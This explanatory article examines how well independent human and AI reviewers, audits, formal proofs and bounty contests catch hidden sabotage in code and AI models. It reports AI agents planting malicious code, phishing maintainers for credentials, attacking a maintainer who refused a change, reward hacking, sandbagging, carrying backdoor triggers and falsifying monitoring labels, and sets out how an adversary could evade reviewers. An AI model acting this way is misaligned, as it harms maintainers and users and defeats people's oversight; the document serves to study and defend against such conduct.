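An adversary can also try to bypass the reviewers. SC Media reports that the agent sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer to try to get their login details and accept the change itself. If that had worked, the agent could have accepted the change no matter how many people had objected.

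### Maintainers who say no

The maintainer of myNetwork could rely on an outsider's evidence, but others have had to resist an agent with less support. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's pull request. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

In 2026, a maintainer at Fedora, one of the Linux distributions whose test editions included the xz backdoor, reportedly gave in to an AI agent's persistent justifications and merged a change that turned out to be faulty. The agent need not have been malicious, since an agent can defend an honest mistake just as persistently as a planted flaw.

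The Fedora case is still relevant to hidden adversaries because it concerns the last of the four conditions for catching one, which is that the people in charge heed a warning. A maintainer who doubts a change has to keep finding reasons to refuse it, while an agent can produce another plausible answer in seconds and doesn't get tired. Extra reviewers could help by sharing the work of arguing. But if each of them drops an objection after a reasonable-sounding reply, a project can accept a change even though many reviewers noticed a problem with it.

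One reported merge and two refusals are too few to show how often maintainers give way. They do suggest that it's useful not to accept a long series of explanations in place of a test, whoever provides them.

### What the agent understood

When AISI first reported the incident, it couldn't say whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the targets as real and sometimes called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

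In October, AISI published a longer investigation by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue from each version in a simulation with no internet connection, and also asked it directly about the maintainer.

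With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but it continued the attack in all 25 trials with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Five other models also frequently attacked when they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people, although for some of them this mismatch between words and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

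Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human developer who used Claude could have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seemed to favour whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They acknowledged that their evidence for the cause was indirect, because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

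Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. It had already studied four other incidents in which its models reached the real internet during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, that earlier study found that Mythos 5 had the same bias towards treating real targets as simulated. AISI was also sharing the records of its incident with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

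The agent's beliefs made little difference to the people reviewing myNetwork, because the code would have been just as harmful to users if the agent had sincerely thought they were imaginary. Its reasoning matters more to anyone who hopes to catch an agent by reading its thoughts, since those thoughts may contain no admission of wrongdoing if the agent has convinced itself that a target is fake.

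### Could it happen again?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and outsiders whom the model was not supposed to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. None of the other six did so in more than 8 per cent. The GPT-6 Astra result is hard to interpret because the model usually said the responses it was getting were fabricated.

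Newer Anthropic models did much better, at 1 per cent or less. But they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that didn't look like a test.

When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the newer Anthropic models mostly said that the attack was harmful or against the rules. A maintainer's refusal is a practical obstacle, so it can stop an agent that wouldn't respond to moral appeals. The agent may not stop for long, though. After Demir challenged the pull request, it considered trying again under a new identity.

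The fear of exposure that Raymond relied on is therefore unlikely to deter an agent that can open another account. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher who specialises in such attacks, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the number of attempts.

An adversary that doesn't mind which project it gets into benefits from making many independent attempts, just as reviewers are supposed to benefit from making many independent checks. Suppose every project has a 95 per cent chance of rejecting a malicious change, independently of the others. An agent that tries one project will probably fail, but one that tries 50 has a 92 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

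## Do AI reviewers add the independence that human ones lack?

Sinan Can Demir used an AI chatbot to check his suspicion about the myNetwork code. AI models can also search code that nobody suspects, and a project can assign one to every file, including the dull ones that volunteers skip. They would help most against a hidden adversary if they caught what people miss and didn't all miss the same things.

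### Old flaws in well-read code

Google's AI agent Big Sleep looks for unknown vulnerabilities in software. Google Project Zero (2024) reported its first find in real software in October 2024, a flaw in the database program SQLite, and the developers fixed it the same day. In 2025 Big Sleep found a second SQLite flaw, which Google said was "only known to threat actors", according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Techzine reports that years of manual inspection and fuzzing had missed this flaw. Fuzzing means automatically running a program on huge numbers of inputs to see whether any of them crash it.

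The second flaw resembles a planted one because somebody knew about it and kept it secret. But Big Sleep had clues to guide its search. Google's security analysts had already seen signs that someone was preparing an attack, although they couldn't identify the flaw the attacker planned to use.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found much older flaws. The table lists examples from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and two from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, which also covers flaws found by other AI models.

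| Program | Age of the flaw | What had missed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Developers known for careful security reviews |
| Firefox, in code that transforms documents | 20 years | Firefox's reviews, testing and bug bounty |
| FFmpeg, a video program | 16 years | Human reviewers and every fuzzer used on it |
| Firefox, in code for captions on web forms | 15 years | Firefox's reviews, testing and bug bounty |

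The OpenBSD flaw let an outsider crash a computer remotely. The FFmpeg flaw, which Carlini and colleagues did not consider critical, began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010. All four flaws lasted much longer than the four or five years typical of the projects discussed earlier.

Firefox provides the best count of flaws that human reviewers missed and AI found. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to fixes for 22 security flaws. Mythos Preview then found 271, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, so they were still finding flaws, but they had missed hundreds that AI found.

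### More eyes or better ones?

Mythos Preview found 271 flaws and Opus 4.6 found 22, but these counts may overstate the difference between the models. By the time Mozilla used Mythos Preview, it had also improved its methods and was running many more searches in parallel.

Carlini and colleagues describe a cleaner comparison, which held the number of attempts constant. They ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and another older model each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which neither older model managed.

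The number of attempts still mattered. The project that found the OpenBSD flaw took about 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file, so most of the extra runs helped meet the first condition for catching a flaw, which is that someone examines the right place.

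However, the model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the search started with the highest-rated files. This is a sensible way to find accidental flaws, but an adversary would prefer to hide a deliberate one in a file that the model rates as harmless.

Better models also made it practical to run many searches. Mozilla had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read code, but they raised too many false alarms for wide use. Newer systems write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and discard any that the test can't reproduce. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

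That record is perfect partly because Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, the type of flaw behind Heartbleed. It did so because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. No equivalent tool can confirm that a login rule is malicious. These results, like the lists of known backdoors, also can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

### Flaws planted for a contest

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) does give a catch rate. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran this contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software for the August 2025 final, and the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them, or 86 per cent. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent. The finalists also found at least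 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

People planted the 63 flaws deliberately, but most of the flaws imitated past accidents. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fuzzing under ideal conditions could find 34 of them. The AI systems found 22 that fuzzing couldn't. For 15 of those 22, the system had a list of recent changes to examine, much like a reviewer of a pull request, which showed roughly where to look.

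A few of the planted flaws were backdoors. At least three were crude and had an obvious label in the code, and the AI systems found at least two of these that fuzzing had missed. Another was deliberately hard to read, and no system repaired it. These are too few cases to give a useful detection rate, and the labels would have made the crude backdoors easier to recognise.

The contest also tested how well the systems judged 13 warnings from other tools, eight of them real and five false. FuzzingBrain, one of the finalists, confirmed seven real warnings and no false ones. The overall winner confirmed six real warnings and two false ones, a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, though on a tiny sample. Two other systems, which gave verdicts on both real and false warnings, were right about ten and nine of the 13 respectively.

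Two features of AIxCC probably made the systems look better than they would against a hidden adversary. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave visibly. A backdoor that admits someone with a secret key might never cause a visible failure. The organisers also didn't adapt the flaws to defeat the finalists. A real adversary could run publicly available models on a malicious change before submitting it and keep revising until none of them flagged it, which is much harder to do with human reviewers.

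However, the AI may have been able to understand the nine flaws that every system missed. Several systems broke down partway through, and others couldn't handle very large programs. AI has also improved greatly since 2025.

The contest also gave some evidence that people remain useful. Zhang and colleagues separately asked an AI coding agent to repair the planted flaws. In 53 cases, its repair passed every automatic check, but two people examined these repairs by hand and found that 20 of them were wrong. Some of those 20 hid the symptom without fixing the cause.

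### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The old flaws are good evidence that AI and human reviewers miss different things. A project with only human reviewers should therefore gain a lot from its first AI reviewer, as breast screening did from adding an AI to two radiologists. The project may gain much less from adding a second AI model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

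Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

A more relevant measure for code review would be how often two models miss the same flaw. This one shows whether they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A reviewer who misses a flaw can only say that the code looks fine, so two models that miss the same flaw will give the same wrong answer.

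Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that can be adapted to this question. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of zero means the models agree no more often than independence predicts, and a κ of one means they always agree. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions by chance. If they agreed on 91 per cent, κ would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5.

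For two reviewers with the same detection probability p, this gives:

chance that both miss = (1 − p)² + κ × p × (1 − p)

The formula has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's, and its second term is the penalty for correlated misses. At p = 0.30, two reviewers catch 51 per cent of flaws if they are independent, and about 40 per cent if κ is 0.5 (an invented value). If κ is 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

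Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued, the models best at finding flaws may also be the least independent of one another. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before on general knowledge and reasoning, so the mistakes today's models make when looking for subtle backdoors could be more or less correlated.

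AI judges also seem to overrate answers from models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time, though that model had scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The same judge rated a larger model from the Llama family as right 67 per cent of the time, compared with a multiple-choice score of 51 per cent. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A project that uses AI to write its code should therefore be wary of asking a closely related model to approve that code.

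### Ten copies of one model

Copies of the same model are the least independent reviewers. They share the same training and internal settings, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. Running a model again still sometimes catches what it missed the first time, because models usually generate text partly at random.

Suppose a model can recognise 80 per cent of flaws, and each copy of it has a 50 per cent chance of noticing any one of these. One copy catches 40 per cent of all flaws and ten copies catch almost 80 per cent, but more copies can't raise this above 80 per cent because none of them can recognise the remaining flaws. By comparison, ten reviewers who each caught 40 per cent of flaws, and whose misses were independent, would catch more than 99 per cent. An adversary who planted a flaw the model can't recognise would escape every copy.

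Adding a different model could help, depending on how many of the same flaws both models miss. If each misses 20 per cent of flaws and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of flaws get past both. If the second model also misses three-quarters of the flaws the first one misses, 15 per cent get past both.

Carlini and colleagues assigned different files to copies of a model, partly because copies searching the same project might otherwise find the same bug hundreds of times. Giving copies different instructions may not be enough to prevent such overlap. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that code written by one model was less varied than the code in its training data, and that changing the instructions or the amount of randomness didn't solve this.

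### How agents influence one another

AI reviewers can also lose whatever independence they have by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a related problem in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit honest code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

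Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents who could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 4 per cent cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94 per cent cheated when it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. That is a high catch rate, but the cheats broke an explicit rule and nobody had disguised them as honest mistakes. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, nearly always after seeing that cheat marked as rejected.

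The agents probably copied cheats partly because they treated acceptance as permission. They copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, and some gave the acceptance as their reason. The record also showed them code that passed the faulty test, which probably contributed too and would explain why many agents copied rejected cheats.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When one teammate had cheated and nobody warned the others, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 after one warning and to two after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated even after a warning.

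The experiments show that an earlier approval can greatly change what an agent does. They don't show that an AI reviewer would approve a backdoor because another reviewer had, since these agents were writing code, not reviewing it. Starting afresh seemed to remove most of the influence. After a cheat was accepted, 70 per cent of agents that continued in the same conversation cheated again on a second problem. When new agents took over with only written notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents with no such history. AI reviewers should probably work in separate sessions, without seeing each other's verdicts.

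Some models are less easily influenced. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In an informal test described in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's resistance may depend on the setting.

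Signs of the same influence also appear outside experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The strength of the effect is unclear, because the agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### Proof instead of reading

Formal verification doesn't rely on readers to notice a flaw. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and a person or an AI model writes a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. For the same reason,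 a valid proof holds even if an adversary wrote it.

Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). They started with the libraries' existing fuzzing tests, which try as many inputs as time allows. The proofs cover every possible input under 64 megabytes. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) put the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines. Human reviewers couldn't read that much, but they don't need to because a proof checker verifies the proofs.

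Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. An attempted proof is a demanding review because it succeeds only if every case works, including cases no reader would think to check.

The guarantee is strong but narrow. It covers 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, the proof shows that the compiled program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. Such a proof would probably have ruled out Heartbleed, a bug that made a server read past the end of a message, if a test had reached the faulty code.

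It wouldn't rule out a backdoor that lets in anyone with a secret key, because a program with such a backdoor can still finish normally. To exclude the backdoor, the specification would have to state who may log in and require the program to refuse everybody else. Specifications can describe what a program should do as well as how it mustn't fail. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression method, follows the published standard. Such a proof leaves an adversary much less room, but somebody has to write down the correct behaviour first, and most software has no such standard.

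The proofs also apply only to particular compiled programs, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Unlike reading source code, checking compiled programs would also cover a change made while preparing a release, as happened to Webmin. But most people run versions compiled for other chips, and the proofs don't automatically apply to those.

Lastly, the specification can be wrong. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes AI agents whose supposed solutions to mathematical problems passed a proof checker because one agent had found a way to change what the problems meant. An adversary could likewise leave a rule out of a specification, or define "authorised user" slightly too broadly, and then supply a valid proof. People still need to review the specification, and they can all overlook the same missing rule.

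## What does this imply for people watching AI systems for sabotage?

Formal proofs cover only what someone has specified, so people still have to judge most of what AI systems do. AI systems submit much of their work as ordinary pull requests, so the lessons of code review apply directly. An AI model, like a human adversary, could put a flaw in a neglected file, make it look like an honest mistake, or choose a type of flaw that most reviewers miss.

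Some differences make the job harder. AI models can produce more work than people can read. They know more about some subjects than the person checking them, who may not be able to tell a bad decision from a clever one. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and a fault in the model will be in every copy.

A company watching its AI agents has other advantages that the xz project didn't have with Jia Tan. It can record everything the agents do and read it later. After the July 2026 incident, AISI went back through all 122 runs, using both automated scans and experts. A company can also give a model the same task again with one detail changed, or test it before trusting it with anything important.

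Even having many copies of a model can help reviewers. If the model sabotages 300 tasks and reviewers have a 1 per cent chance of catching each act, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and one clear catch is a reason to distrust every copy. But reviewers who can't recognise that kind of sabotage will miss it all 300 times.

### More changes than people can read

The best data on reviewers' workload come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. During the study, pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the total number of pull requests more than tripled. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written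 by AI.

The number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so each of them handled about twice as many pull requests.

| | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, as an index | 100 | 310 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its starting level, and the share with no human review rose from 11% to about 32%, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully before approving them, but the company had no record of it.

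He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed and no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is fairly reassuring about ordinary mistakes, although they warned that such measures miss many defects. It is much less reassuring about sabotage, because people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

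Other evidence points the same way. In a survey of 239 people, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 78 per cent had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in open-source projects run by AI developers, human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines had fallen by more than half since early 2024. It also examined 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30 per cent by 2026, or about 40 per cent when counting only projects that were active throughout.

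Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Many reviewers cope by using AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13 per cent used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. This saves time, but people who read only what a model recommends will miss any sabotage it classifies as harmless. If the same model wrote the code, they are also relying on the code's author to explain it.

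### When people do look at the code

People can read insecure code and still accept it. In an early experiment, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*) gave 20 professional developers coding assistants they had secretly altered to suggest insecure code. Another ten developers worked without an assistant.

Half of the 20 had a tool that wrote whole passages of code from a description. Between seven and nine of these ten accepted each of its four insecure suggestions, and seven accepted all four. The other ten had a tool that only completed code as they typed, and three or four of them accepted each insecure suggestion. The tools didn't cause all the insecure code, since nine of the ten people without one also wrote an insecure database query. But only one of the nine who finished the encryption task without a tool chose a weak method, compared with eight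 of the ten who had the passage-writing tool.

None of the eight security specialists who had an assistant used a safe encryption key, while two of the other 12 developers did. Most of the specialists knew about such risks in general, but many were unfamiliar with safe encryption practice. They said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

The experiment was small, the code was not for real use, and today's AI reviewers would probably flag its textbook flaws. But it is still concerning that several people ran the code and submitted it once the output looked right, because a well-made backdoor would pass that test.

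In a 2026 test, the sabotage was subtler and people were asked to look for it. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes nine AI research projects, each with an honest version and one or two versions altered so that the experiment reached the wrong conclusion. Each reviewer had about two hours to examine a project that had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged. Reviewers could use AI models and received a report from a model that had already examined the project.

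Given one sabotaged project and one honest one, the reviewers would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best AI model working without human help would do so 77 per cent of the time. When a project was sabotaged, the reviewers' first suggested correction was right 38 per cent of the time, and the model's was right 42 per cent of the time.

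These reviewers were not independent of the AI, because they relied on it heavily and started with its report. On four of the sabotaged projects, every type of reviewer, human or AI, found the problem less than 20 per cent of the time, even with five guesses. Reviewers were better at spotting outright errors in code than decisions that looked reasonable but ruined the experiment. Honest projects also contained many odd decisions, which drew suspicion away from the real sabotage. AI models have improved since, but that can also make them better at designing sabotage.

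### Auditing the model

People can examine the model itself instead of checking every piece of work it produces. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to hide this aim, then asked four teams to investigate it separately. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

If every team had a 75 per cent chance and their misses were independent, at least one of two teams would succeed 94 per cent of the time, which would be a strong case for adding a second team. But with only four results, each team's chance could have been as low as about 25 per cent. The exercise also didn't test whether the teams would accuse an innocent model.

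A later exercise did, with much worse results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which did this, and a team of three or four people spent 160 hours of work trying to identify them. The team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two models that were hiding their abilities and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

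The test was deliberately hard, because the other side had added harmless quirks to the innocent models to cause false alarms, and it involved only one team. Still, it shows that skilled people with plenty of time can do worse than chance when somebody is trying to mislead them.

Taylor and colleagues had more success fixing the guilty models than identifying them. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both models' full performance on that test. Some innocent models also improved, so the training was a poor way to tell which models were guilty. But a company could apply it to every model without knowing which ones needed it, whereas a software project has no equivalent treatment for a contributor it vaguely distrusts.

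Detection is far easier when a model makes little effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that didn't. One experienced auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours, with the help of an AI agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations.

The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but it averaged their scores with those of thousands of others and left them out of its summary. Averaging caused much the same problem as majority voting does. The human auditor found the incriminating conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores.

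### Different methods and repeated searches

AuditBench has enough data to compare adding a new method with repeating the same one. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if one was correct. The agent succeeded in 36 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write a wide range of prompts.

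For some behaviours, the method made a large difference. The agent discovered one model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs when it used ordinary conversation, but in 15 of 16 when it used either of two other tools. By the simple formula, it would take about 43 ordinary runs to match a single run with either tool.

A method that is worse on average can still be worth adding. Giving the agent the results of a separate automated audit lowered its overall success rate to 31 per cent, but it detected a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 of 64 without those results. If runs are independent, two ordinary runs would both miss this tendency 54 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for one run of each kind.

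However, extra tools helped little with the models that were hardest to audit. No tool improved the agent's success rate on them by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it. Some tools produced false leads, which the agent followed instead of searching more widely. The agent was a small model, and a stronger one might ignore more of the false leads.

### What public crowds find

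AI companies also invite outsiders to look for faults. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They cover security flaws in AI products and, in Anthropic's case, failures of a model's safety measures. The Anthropic programme was open only to invited participants.

Crowds are good at finding failures that anyone can see. When the hackers' conference DEF CON offered a bounty for AI flaws, most reports described ways to get a model past its safety limits, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). Many early reports contained a single prompt that produced a harmful answer, with no evidence of a wider fault. The organisers started paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for proof of a systematic failure. The small payments kept people interested but also encouraged them to mass-produce examples.

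Participants in public testing contests sometimes look for subtle problems. OpenAI's contest to test its gpt-oss models drew more than 600 submissions, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by ndurner, a participant. One of ndurner's findings was that a model could underperform when it suspected it was being tested.

A planted behaviour is harder for a crowd to find if only a particular trigger sets it off. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find such triggers in three large models and a smaller practice model. Entrants could talk to the models and study their internal workings, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. About 15 people solved the practice model, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to the firm's final count, reported in tushard's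 *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but merely mentioning pi often worked too, which probably explains why so many people found it. The count leaves out people who tried and failed, so it isn't enough to calculate a detection probability, but it suggests that detection drops steeply from easy cases to hard ones.

In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026), one of the entrants, reported solving all three large models, which conflicts with Jane Street's count. Jane Street could check such reports because it had planted the backdoors. A company investigating a real model would have no answers to check them against, and a larger crowd would send it a larger number of confident reports like Kruger's.

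An earlier contest had better results. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists five successful entries in a search for four planted triggers. Two found all four, two found three and one found one, and each entry used a different method. The entrants knew how many triggers to look for, which nobody would know about a real model.

### What the evidence favours

A team that already has a few people reading code should usually add a different kind of check before it adds another reader, such as running the program, auditing the model that wrote it, or using a reviewing model from another developer. Combining different methods worked better than repeating one with railway software, mammograms and several of the AuditBench models. An adversary can still look for a flaw that every method misses.

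A company has to plant test flaws to find out how well any of this works. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to have an AI system try to undermine a company's research and see whether the usual oversight catches it. Reliable figures take many attempts, since reviewers would have to catch all of 59 planted flaws before the company could be reasonably confident that they catch more than 95 per cent.

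Even then, the result would apply only to similar flaws. In AuditBench, average success on the same hidden behaviours ranged from 22 to 51 per cent, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. A poor score on planted flaws is therefore more informative than a good one. The company also has to track the planted flaws so that none reaches users, as Pvote's researchers did on a very small scale.

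Reviewers should be separate from the author. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes frontier models sabotaging code and falsifying labels for AI monitoring, which is a good reason not to let a model grade its own work or that of its copies. Using another company's model helps, but probably less than it seems, because models from different companies share many errors. Reviewers need to know what a change is for. They can learn this from the person who requested the work, and read the author's explanation after forming their own view.

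Who or what approved a change also matters, because one agent can control several accounts. A company can record which model wrote and reviewed each change, but open-source projects mostly depend on contributors to disclose this. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17 per cent of pull requests by mid-2026, and considered this a minimum. Identity checks should apply only to approvals, so that strangers like Sinan Can Demir can still object.

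People can't read everything carefully, so someone has to choose what they read. It makes sense to start with the changes that look riskiest, but an adversary will try to make sabotage look routine. Reserving some of the reviewers' time for changes picked at random would give every change some chance of being read carefully.

Random checks are much better at finding a common problem than a rare one. Bodkin and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of a company's projects have a problem, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 5 per cent of projects have a problem, the same chance requires 90 audits. If only one project in 1,000 contains sabotage, the same formula gives about 4,600 audits, and the auditors would still have to recognise the sabotage.

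Finally, reviewers need the power to stop a change. Experts publicly identified the weakness in Dual EC but couldn't make anyone drop it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a system in which independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to halt any release that depended on that research until they could. This would make it harder to approve work that nobody has understood, but it wouldn't necessarily expose sabotage, because people can understand a design and still miss a flaw in it.

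Nobody has tried the system yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access, and that competition could lead companies to weaken the rules. They would prefer auditors the company doesn't choose.

Giving reviewers this power also makes their false alarms more harmful. After its first 160 hours, the team in the sandbagging exercise would have blocked three models that weren't sandbagging and released one of the two that were. A temporary halt while someone else investigates would limit that harm, but it wouldn't have stopped the sandbagging model the team had cleared.
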